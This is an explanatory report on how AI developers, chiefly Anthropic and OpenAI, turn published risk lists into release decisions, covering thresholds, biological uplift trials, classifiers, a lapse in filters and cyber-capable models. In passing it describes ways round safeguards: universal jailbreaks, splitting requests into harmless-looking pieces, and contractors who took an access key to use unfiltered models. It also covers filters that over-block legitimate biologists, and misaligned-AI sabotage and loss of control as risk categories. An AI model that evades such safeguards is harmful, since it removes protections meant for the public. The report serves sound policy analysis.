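# How AI developers turn risk taxonomies into release decisions

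## From a list of harms to a decision to release

A risk taxonomy is a published list that sorts the possible harms of artificial intelligence (AI) into named categories, such as biological weapons, invasion of privacy or manipulation. Researchers, standards bodies, lawmakers and the companies that build the most capable models have all written such lists. The lists begin to matter in practice when a company is about to release a new model and someone has to decide which of the listed harms to test for, what result would be worrying, and whether a worrying result is a reason to delay the release.

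Developers set out part of that decision in a safety framework, a published policy on how they assess severe risks and what they will do about them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and by December 2025 twelve frameworks were public, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea. Most of the twelve cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, and about half cover automated AI research. Many other listed harms, including hate speech, bad medical advice and sexual content, mostly fall to different teams with different rules.

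### Eight links

Eight steps lead from an entry in a list of harms to the public account of a released model. An invented example can illustrate them all: a developer worries that its next model will help people make counterfeit medicines.

"Counterfeit medicines" is a *harm category*, one entry in the list. It covers anything from pressing tablets in a garage to forging a label, so the developer's staff write a *threat model*, a specific account of who causes the harm, by what steps, and what the AI contributes. Theirs describes a small criminal group with no chemist that uses the AI to produce tablets that look like a heart drug but contain none of it. This threat model doesn't cover forged labels, though nobody decided that they were harmless.

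The staff next set a *capability threshold*, the level of ability at which the developer says stronger protections are necessary. They choose the point at which the model can help a person with no pharmaceutical training make a tablet that passes a pharmacist's inspection. They cannot ethically recruit volunteers to make fake heart pills, so they use a *proxy evaluation*, a test of something measurable that stands in for the harm. The test has two hundred written questions on tablet-making, marked against pharmacists' answers. The staff also write a *red-team brief*, the instructions for people who try to make a model behave harmfully before release. Under this brief, ten testers try to extract a complete production plan within a day.

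The model matches the pharmacists on most questions, and two testers get most of a plan. The staff must make a *judgement* about whether these results cross the threshold. A judgement that the model is below the threshold is called a *rule-out*, but the evidence here doesn't support one. The staff therefore add a *safeguard*, a measure that lowers the risk from a capable model. They choose a filter that blocks questions about tablet formulation, except from verified manufacturers. Some *residual risk* remains, because a patient user could split a request into harmless-looking pieces. The *launch gate* is the condition the developer must meet, or the review it must pass, before release. Here, the chief executive will approve the model once testers have tried for a week to get round the filter and failed. Finally, the developer publishes a *system card*, the public report on the model's tests,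 risks and safeguards. It includes the score and a sentence about the filter, but omits the questions because they might instruct a counterfeiter.

In practice, developers follow roughly this order but return to earlier steps more often. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff first run automated proxy tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have crossed a capability threshold. They compile the results in a Capabilities Report for an internal committee, which may ask for slower work, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, in which they list the measures against each route to harm and estimate the remaining risk.

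Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes more judgement than the word "threshold" suggests. A poor score on a proxy test can help to show that a model lacks an ability, but a good score does not establish that the model could do the real task. OpenAI acknowledges this in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), a companion document published in May to explain how the company meets Californian and European rules. When its staff cannot rule out an ability, the company has sometimes acted as if the model had it. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out its highest level of cyberattack capability in Astra, then an unreleased model, and that it was pausing internal work that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Google DeepMind also writes in its *Frontier Safety Framework*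 (2026) that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

### The published lists

Lists of harms differ because their makers wanted them for different purposes. Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind wrote one of the earliest for language models in 2021. It describes 21 risks in six areas, including discrimination, misinformation, malicious use and environmental damage. They meant it as an overview for researchers, so it includes harms that no test of a single model could detect, such as the effect of automation on job quality. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote its generative AI profile, published in July 2024, for managers. The profile names 12 risks and suggests many voluntary actions to address them. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks, needed categories that it could score. Its AILuminate benchmark covers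 12 hazards, including violent crime, hate, and suicide and self-harm, and tests each with a set of prompts. This design is better at detecting harms that appear in a single answer than those that build up over months of conversation.

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* has by far the longest of these lists, with 314 entries at the finest level. Researchers at several American universities and two companies compiled it by reading eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI developers, line by line and without using language models. They made an entry for each risk that a policy explicitly mentioned, then grouped the entries into 45 categories, those into 16, and those into four.

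A list built this way records what companies and governments have thought to write down. The researchers found that nearly all company policies cover security threats to other computer systems, while only six of the 13 sets of policies they compared explicitly address AI that operates unsafely on its own. A longer list is also not necessarily better, since some entries come from Chinese rules against "subverting state power", and the researchers observe that enforcing such rules amounts to censorship. They add that the breadth of a company's policy does not measure its actual work on safety.

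The researchers deliberately left out safety frameworks because they wanted to compare uses that companies legally prohibit with binding prohibitions by governments. So the longest of the lists omits the documents in which developers write their conditions for launching a model.

Lawmakers have worked from the other end, with a few severe harms. In July 2025 the European Commission released a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), the part of the Code for the most capable models, specifies four systemic risks. In OpenAI's rendering they are:

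- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical systems.
- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN):** enabling attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the strategic distortion of human behaviour, for example through influence operations or election interference.
- **Loss of control:** people's inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

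According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, companies that sign the Code commit to analysing each risk, setting criteria for acceptable risk, and deciding on that basis whether to proceed. Each developer sets its own criteria, but in the passage that METR reproduces, the Code requires signatories to define measurable tiers for every risk they identify, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

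The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), better known as SB 53, relies on a single defined term, "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The definition does not include voter manipulation, which is one of the EU's four risks.

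Developers use similar words for much larger events than Californian law does. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework reserves "severe harm" for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains no figure. The company applies "catastrophic" to harms such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, and covers the statutory meaning in a separate compliance document. A model could therefore pose a catastrophic risk under Californian law while falling well short of one under its developer's framework.

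### Two tracks inside a developer

The gap between 314 entries and three or four leads to a division of labour, which OpenAI (2025) described in an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit. A preparedness team forecasts and measures potentially catastrophic capabilities. Separate platform safety teams write the usage policies, monitor how people use deployed models, enforce the policies, and share what they learn with the other teams. Usage policies are a developer's rules on what people may do with its models, and they cover many harms that are less than catastrophic. Routine safety tests support these policies, for example by checking whether a model refuses requests that they forbid.

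The other two companies split the work in much the same way. Anthropic leaves concerns outside its scaling policy to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. Google DeepMind refers to Google's wider "AI responsibility and safety practices". Both tracks can use some of the same safeguards, such as filters and account bans.

The catastrophic and routine tracks differ most in how much they can affect a launch. Almost all written conditions for release concern catastrophic risks. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks it compared. None of the three frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind sets a comparable condition for harassment, sexual content or emotional dependence. Executives can still delay a model after a bad result on a routine test, but that is at their discretion, and an outsider can't predict their decision from the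 frameworks.

For the many harms on the usage-policy track, much of the protection thus comes after release, through monitoring and enforcement. This works only while the developer runs the service. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* points out that when a company lets people download a model and run it on their own machines, as Meta has done with its Llama models, it has no platform on which to enforce its rules against most users. The company can therefore do little after launch about problems it failed to catch beforehand.

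### Who decides

At OpenAI, the final decision is made by "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee whose members Leadership appoints for one-year terms, reviews the two reports and recommends a course. Leadership can reject the group's advice or decide without the group, which OpenAI says does not have the ability to "filibuster". A committee of the board can examine decisions, and the board can reverse them.

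OpenAI asks the group to assess models against two levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI commits not to deploy it until safeguards sufficiently minimise that risk. A model at the Critical level presents a meaningful risk of a new kind of route to severe harm, with no ready precedent, and OpenAI then requires safeguards during development as well. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, the framework allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements. OpenAI must disclose the change publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully raise overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer.

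Google DeepMind builds its framework around Critical Capability Levels, the levels of ability at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In April 2026 it added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. When a model reaches a critical level, staff must write a safety case, an argument that they have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The company reviews this case before an external launch (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). It allows the launch only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the residual risk acceptable, but it does not name a person or committee. One commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new governance section thin, which seems fair because the section is a single paragraph.

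At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy) together make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any deployment that depends on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in choosing the board. But if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the risk report first.

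The rules binding those two people have loosened. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the original version had included a promise to pause if the company could not put adequate mitigations in place in time. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. It reasons that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. Anthropic still makes a firm promise to delay in certain cases, chiefly when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. METR's count of nine frameworks with conditions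 for halting deployment predates this change.

In practice, insiders at all three companies decide whether to launch, on the advice of other insiders. The safeguards against a bad decision are how much the decision-makers must write down beforehand and who can overrule them. OpenAI and Anthropic have published more about both than Google DeepMind has.

### Three ways to fail in translation

A harm can get lost anywhere between the list and the gate, and the losses take three main forms.

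A category is *dropped* when it is on a list but has no later test or launch condition. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, saying it did not fit the new criteria for inclusion, and left it to usage rules and misuse investigations. In the same revision, OpenAI took the milder step of demoting nuclear and radiological weapons from the categories it tracks for every major release to a list of research topics, because people without access to classified information cannot fully study them. A category can also remain in name only. OpenAI's governance framework lists harmful manipulation as one of the EU's four risks, but it is the only one for which the company has set no tiers.

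Developers *merge* categories when two harms share a threshold or a test, so evidence about one has to stand for both. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons as one category. It prioritizes biological tests because biological weapons are potentially the graver threat, and it uses the results to set the level for the whole category. A model with unusual skill in chemistry but ordinary skill in biology could therefore go unnoticed. In April 2026, Google DeepMind merged misalignment (the risk that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend) into the same domain as automated AI research.

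A category is *badly operationalized* when its threshold or test measures the wrong thing, or when nobody can tell whether a model has met it. One example is Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which is meant to detect the beginning of dramatic self-improvement by AI. After revising the wording twice in 2026, Anthropic wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

None of these is necessarily a mistake. A company may have good reasons to drop a harm it cannot measure or to combine two that arise together, but those reasons need checking case by case, and the available evidence makes that harder than it should be. Most of the evidence comes from public documents. Successive versions of the frameworks are the most useful, because comparing them shows exactly what was removed, and the change logs often give the official reason. Leaked files, press reports and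 interviews with current or former staff sometimes reveal what people argued about or how much time they had, although each comes from someone with a partial view.

Companies keep internal records that would answer many of these questions. OpenAI commits to documenting the reports that reach its Safety Advisory Group, along with the group's decision and reasoning, but says it may redact or summarise what it publishes. Anthropic shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees and publishes a version with some passages removed. Outsiders have seen very few such records, so an account of why a company dropped or changed a risk category usually relies on the company's stated reason.

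## Biological and chemical weapons at Anthropic

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has a fuller public record on biological weapons than on any other harm. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, compared the biological tests of eight developers for the research group Epoch AI. They counted ten different tests for one Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4, and four for OpenAI's models of the same period. Four of the eight developers had published nothing on the subject.

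### The threat and the threshold

Anthropic's main threat model concerns a person or small group with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. In the policy in force in May 2025, Anthropic set its lower threshold, CBRN-3, at the ability to "significantly help" such people create or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and deploy it. The company reasoned that a model with this ability could greatly increase the number of people able to cause such damage, and saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve as quickly. A higher threshold, CBRN-4, concerned state programmes with moderate resources and their own experts.

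A model that crossed the CBRN-3 threshold would need AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections against misuse of the model and theft of its weights (the numerical files that make up a trained model). Models below the threshold stayed on the ASL-2 baseline.

The policy attaches no number to "significantly", so the staff who designed the tests had to choose one. They also had to decide what kind of help counts. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic's account of the May 2025 decision, reports that the biosecurity experts the company consulted saw most of the danger in long processes that demand knowledge and skill and often fail partway. A model might therefore add a lot of risk by helping someone through weeks of failed attempts, but little by supplying a single fact from a textbook. Anthropic measures the help against what people could do with the tools available in 2023,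 and it keeps the specific scenarios secret to avoid encouraging anyone.

### The tests on Claude Opus 4

The system card for Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests. A rule-in test has to show that the model has a dangerous ability. This is harder than ruling one out and usually requires a human uplift trial, which compares people who have the model with people who don't.

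In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Staff at the consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group averaged 25%, participants with Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and those with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic divides each assisted score by the control score to get what it calls uplift, which was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. The company had decided beforehand that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable, and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Every participant, with or without Claude, made critical errors.

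Opus 4 therefore fell slightly below the lower threshold, an uplift of 2.8. With the control group averaging 25%, reaching that threshold would have required an average of 70%, seven points higher than people with Opus 4 achieved. Anthropic reports a margin of 13 points either way on both averages. If the control group had averaged 22%, the same Opus 4 score would have produced an uplift of almost 2.9.

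The upper threshold may have been impossible to reach. Ho and Berg point out that five times a starting score of 25% is 125%, which nobody can score if the scale stops at 100%, and Anthropic didn't publish where it stops. The company also gave an alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, anyone starting from 25% would again need a score above 100%.

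The other tests gave mixed results:

| Test | Line set by Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology tasks done by the model alone | Rule-out below 50%, rule-in above 80% | 83% on one task, 72% on the other |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average score of 22.1% | Above the line, as Claude Sonnet 3.7 already was |
| 33 questions on biological weapons | As good as experts or better on more than 80% | Better than experts on 17 |
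| Four sets of general laboratory questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

One result was above a rule-in threshold and another was far below its threshold. Anthropic thought the image test was no longer informative because an older model had already beaten the experts, and that the 33 questions were unreliable because people had graded them by hand. Deloitte's biosecurity staff also spent three days questioning the models. They reported substantially more risk from Opus 4 in some parts of the process, and errors elsewhere that would have caused many attackers to fail.

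The thresholds look odd partly because Anthropic published them. Hardly any other developer had published any. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists seven developers, and only Anthropic has an entry. Ho and Berg also mention an earlier text-based trial by Meta, for Llama 3.

### Acting on a failed rule-out

Anthropic ruled out CBRN-4 for both models and CBRN-3 for Sonnet 4, but it could not rule out CBRN-3 for Opus 4. It did not conclude that Opus 4 had crossed that threshold, but its policy is to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless staff can show that the model is sufficiently far below it. Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 and Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 in May 2025.

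This kind of rule puts the burden of proof on the people who say a model is safe. If Anthropic had instead needed to show that a model was dangerous before strengthening its protections, it could have released Opus 4 with the older ones, because the results above were ambiguous.

The most important new protection was a set of classifiers. These are separate language models that read what users send and what Claude writes, and block a narrow range of harmful information. Anthropic's staff sorted possible uses into prohibited uses, clearly acceptable uses, and uses that might be legitimate but were related to the threat model, then generated artificial examples of each to train the classifiers. The classifiers were mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that reliably get past a model's protections, because an attacker who needs help over a long period needs a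 method that keeps working.

Anthropic also pays outsiders to report such jailbreaks, checks conversations afterwards with slower monitoring, and exempts vetted organisations from some blocks. Testers had found a few potentially effective jailbreaks by launch, and the company says it identified fixes for them. To make the weights harder to steal, it limited how fast data could leave its systems and began requiring two people to authorise certain actions.

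The main argument for adding protections when a dangerous capability can't be ruled out is that a missing classifier might contribute to a pandemic, while an unnecessary one adds some computing expense and blocks some legitimate biologists, and can be turned off later. Anthropic adds that assessing a model takes longer as it nears a threshold, so a firm answer may not come until after the release. The company also wanted practice in running the protections before it was certain to need them, and had started preparing after Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed some improvement on weapons-related proxy tests. Ho and Berg conclude that the company was "largely justified".

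They reach that view even though they think the existing tests don't strongly support the claim that language models can enable amateurs to make biological weapons. Sceptics argue that the real obstacles are hands-on skills and access to a well-equipped laboratory, and a written plan doesn't test either very well. Ho and Berg think the sceptics may overstate the importance of hands-on skill, and note that many people already have laboratory access. But they agree that settling the matter would take physical experiments.

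A precaution based on missing evidence is also hard to end. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it might return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further work showed that the model was below the threshold. Stronger models later made the question largely irrelevant. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company was still acting as though its models had crossed the lower threshold.

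The more serious problem is that the rule was easy to follow in 2025 because Anthropic already had its ASL-3 protections nearly ready. For CBRN-4, it had written only that it expected to require ASL-4 protections, which it planned to specify later. If Anthropic had been unable to rule out that a model had reached CBRN-4, it would have been committed to safeguards it had not yet defined.

### An experiment in a real laboratory

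*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026, reports the kind of physical test that the sceptics wanted. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt biology tasks in a real laboratory with or without help from mid-2025 AI models, roughly the generation of Claude Opus 4. The models made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of tasks.

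This study is better evidence about amateurs than Anthropic's planning trial because it had many more participants, and they had to make something work instead of describing how they would do it. It suggests that a large gain in planning can mostly disappear in the lab, and that Opus 4 may well not have needed ASL-3. That doesn't make the decision wrong, since nobody had the result in May 2025.

The trial can't settle the question for later models, though. A modest real effect can still produce a result that isn't statistically significant. Ho and Berg had also warned, before the trial appeared, that laboratory studies may overstate the danger by giving participants equipment an attacker would struggle to get, or understate it because volunteers have less time and determination than someone planning an attack.

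People also disagree about how much uplift should cause concern. The commentator Zvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic cites a study of 2025 models with an uplift of 1.42. Figures of that size don't worry him much, because he expects AI to speed up nearly all mental work. He worries about a tenfold acceleration, and still more about people becoming able to do things they previously could not do at all. An average score doesn't distinguish well between improving people's performance and giving them new abilities. A model could raise everyone's score by a third without enabling anyone new to complete the whole task, or it could enable two or three people to complete it while leaving most people no better off.

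In April 2026 Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. According to *Section 2*, a set of third-party notes on that card, average scores in a virology uplift trial ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for people using Mythos Preview as an agent. The ratio is about 2.5, close to that of the 2025 planning trial, but the two trials differed, so their results don't form a single series. People using Mythos Preview still made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for those using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

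### From four kinds of weapon to two

The 2025 threshold covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but Anthropic's own tests of Opus 4 covered only biological ones. Anthropic ran no chemical tests because it was giving priority to biology, and drew instead on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes. The US National Nuclear Security Administration ran the nuclear and radiological tests under a partnership that began in February 2024, and shared only high-level metrics and guidance with Anthropic to protect secrets. The new classifiers also covered only biological weapons at first, as Anthropic says in a footnote to its activation report. A reader who saw "CBRN" in the threshold and "ASL-3" on the release could easily have assumed that the classifiers covered all four kinds of weapon.

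In February 2026 Anthropic brought the wording closer to the practice. Version 3.0 of its policy has no nuclear or radiological threshold. It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which the company also calls CB-1 and CB-2:

- **CB-1, non-novel weapons:** the model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and deploy chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.
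- **CB-2, novel weapons:** the model can significantly help better-resourced groups, such as teams backed by experts, make and deploy new weapons with the potential for catastrophes far beyond COVID-19.

The policy's changelog describes version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite but doesn't mention the two missing weapon types. When OpenAI demoted the same pair in 2025, it cited the need for classified information. Anthropic's arrangement with the nuclear agency ran into the same obstacle, since a company that receives only summary figures can hardly set a threshold and publish its results against it. Secrecy is a reasonable explanation for the lack of public tiers, but it doesn't indicate how large the risk is. Outsiders depend on government testers to assess that, and they will not see the results.

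Anthropic has rewritten the upper threshold, CB-2, more heavily than the lower one. Under the February wording, preserved in *CB Threat Models*, another set of third-party notes, a model met CB-2 if it could "significantly help" moderately resourced groups. In May 2026 Anthropic changed this to whether a model could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. A model now crosses the threshold if a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from top programmes could use it to design and deploy a weapon that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. However, Anthropic has lowered the required damage from far beyond that of COVID-19 to comparable or worse.

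The change mattered within three months. In its second Risk Report, published in August, Anthropic wrote that its models may provide significant uplift to the relevant groups but do not meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Under the February wording, writing that the models may provide significant uplift would have come close to admitting that they had crossed the threshold.

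Anthropic says it made the change "to better track the threat model of concern". Whether a model can replace a rare expert is also a more definite test than whether it helps significantly. Zvi accepts replacing an expert as a reasonable main scenario but objects to excluding every other route. He also wants companies to honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count, because otherwise they will find reasons to move the threshold in the rush before a release.

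The immediate stakes were smaller than this suggests, because Anthropic's own plan for a model above CB-2 is to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses and to give policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to the most likely threats. Anthropic recommends much more for the industry, including security good enough that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to steal or modify a model.

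### The version 3.0 rewrite

Version 3.0 centres on that difference between a company plan and an industry recommendation. The policy now includes a table comparing the two at each threshold. For CB-1 they are nearly the same. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and expects to meet its own industry recommendation continuously, although it gives no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting.

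The company also stopped writing fixed lists of controls for future models because it found such lists "overly rigid". It now asks what kind of argument a developer should be able to make about the risk, and which attackers that argument should cover. Anthropic had been moving in this direction since at least October 2024, when it stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one.

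Anthropic now makes these arguments in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months rather than with each new model. A report covers all the company's released models and some internal ones. For each threat, staff describe how the harm could happen, what the models can do, which safeguards are in place, how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify that risk. Experts inside the company write the draft, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it before it goes up for approval. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis.

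A system card can therefore contain a new model's test scores, while the argument that those scores are tolerable is in another document that may be months older.

Anthropic's estimate of the risk from novel weapons is easier to examine than a bare score because it gives a probability for each step. In August 2026, Anthropic estimated that each capable group has a 1% to 10% chance of attempting such a weapon, that each attempt has a 1% to 10% chance of success, and that a successful weapon has a 5% to 20% chance of use per decade. Multiplying these gives a risk of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per group. The totals that Zvi quotes from the report are ten times higher, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is consistent with about ten such groups.

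Zvi thinks several of the inputs are too low, particularly the chance that a weapon escapes by accident, and he distrusts any argument that reaches a small number by multiplying the probabilities of several unlikely steps. He thinks that even a risk of 2% per decade, the top of Anthropic's range, would be very important to contain. The inputs are all estimates, but Anthropic has at least published them, so others can dispute them.

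External review is still limited. The policy requires it only when a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review in other cases, but it did not request one for the August report. In a voluntary review, METR (2026) examined the February report's section on automated research, in which Anthropic argues that the risk is very low, and had access to non-public material. METR did not review the chapters on biological and chemical weapons.

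Critics say that Anthropic broke its promises. Under the May 2025 policy, if the company could not put ASL-3 or an equivalent in place, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the failure was in security, delete the weights. It would also pause training of any equally or more capable model until its security was adequate. Version 3.0 contains no such unconditional steps. Zvi writes that the original idea was to agree in advance on how the company would respond to particular events, and that in practice the industry can't seem to do this.

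Anthropic responds with its argument about the least careful developer setting the pace, and says it would still strongly consider pausing in cases its remaining commitments don't cover. It can also point out that it kept the ASL-3 protections. Zvi concedes that a company that can never relax a rule will never adopt a strict one, and he thinks Anthropic's release decisions so far have been good.

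The critics have the stronger argument about the unconditional promise to stop. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which it pauses and others race ahead, "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise before anything had tested it. Outsiders can place little reliance on a commitment that a company drops when it looks likely to become hard to keep. The complaint about lists of controls is weaker, because Anthropic had never managed to write the list for ASL-4.

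### Eleven months without filters

All of this assumes that the safeguards are running, but Anthropic disclosed in the August 2026 report that they had not been running on some of its own systems. According to The Next Web, from May 2025 until April 2026 the biological classifiers did not run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. The lapse began with the first release under ASL-3. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges.

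The cause was a software flag intended for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so flagged conversations never reached a reviewer. Since 2024, Anthropic's rules had allowed lighter safeguards for internal use and trusted users if access controls and monitoring took their place. Here the monitoring was off, and the access controls depended on outside vendors. Many of those vendors lacked screening "capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", according to Anthropic, so an attacker could probably have got a job with one of them.

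After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had typed. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate red-teaming, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, and no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That is plausible, but it depends on Sonnet 5 having missed very little, since staff read only 92 transcripts out of 133 million exchanges.

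The tests and the threshold had worked as intended, but the company had overlooked some of the places where its models were in use. The first of the new reports, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), appeared in February while the gap was still open, and rated the risk from non-novel weapons "very low but not negligible". Anthropic has since acknowledged that this assessment did not consider the feedback platforms, and in August it retroactively raised the February rating to low. It also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that other, similar problems existed, which is a better reason for the higher rating than anything in the transcripts. Zvi shares that concern and credits the company for publishing the episode. The Next Web found no comparable disclosure from a competitor.

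The same platforms had a second failure. After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and were using models beyond their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

Anthropic has also relaxed some protections on purpose. The Next Web reported in August that the company had loosened the biology safeguards on a public model earlier in the year. The likely reason is that the safeguards were blocking legitimate users. When it introduced the classifiers, Anthropic called mistaken blocks inevitable and promised to reduce them, and Zvi describes the filters on its later models as "draconian". Narrower filters help biologists, and the company may well have judged the trade-off correctly.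 Outsiders can check that a filter became looser, but to tell whether the change let through harmless questions or useful steps towards a weapon, they would need test prompts that Anthropic has good reason to keep private.

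## Cyberattack capability at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's main safety policy has no threshold for cyberattack capability. The July 2026 version lists four capabilities that call for stronger protections: making known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, making new kinds, sabotage by misaligned AI, and automated research. Yet the company's most restrictive release decisions of 2026 were largely about hacking. In April it withheld a model from the public because the model could be used to attack other people's software. In June it released a successor with filters that stop most users from getting help with hacking.

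OpenAI has had a framework with written levels of cyber capability since December 2023, and it has published what would make it act. Anthropic relies on its own judgement about cyber risk, so the two approaches can be compared fairly directly.

### Where Anthropic covers cyber risk

The Responsible Scaling Policy gives no reason for the gap. The versions in force in 2025 listed cyber operations as something to investigate but set no threshold for them, and the current table omits them. Scale may be part of the explanation, since Anthropic wants the policy to stay focused on "the catastrophic risks we prioritize most" and most cyberattacks fall far short of its definition of catastrophic. But a successful attack on several countries' power grids or banks might not, so scale doesn't fully justify leaving out the whole category.

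California's SB 53 partly filled the gap by naming cyberattacks in its definition of catastrophic risk and requiring large developers to publish a framework for managing such risks. Shortly before the law took effect on 1 January 2026, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyber offence along with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI, and loss of control. The framework sorts model capabilities into tiers for each risk. It also covers mitigations, protection of model weights and response to safety incidents.

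Anthropic uses the compliance framework to meet SB 53 and other regulations, and keeps the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it thinks best practice should be. The compliance framework covers cyber risk, but the voluntary policy's thresholds don't. When it announced the framework, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies can't quietly abandon such commitments when competition intensifies. Anthropic didn't connect any cyber tier to a decision to withhold a model.

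Anthropic also reports cyber test results in its system cards. A reader can see from them whether one model is better at hacking exercises than the last, but without a threshold can't tell what result would have stopped the release.

### Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but declined to release it generally. It reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to selected partners, including large technology companies and maintainers of widely used software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The partners were meant to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers had a comparable tool.

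A model's skill at finding software flaws could also help attackers, and Anthropic considered no existing safeguard sufficient to prevent that, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The flaws a model reports are stronger evidence of its capability than a score on a written test, because the people who maintain the software can confirm whether the flaws are real.

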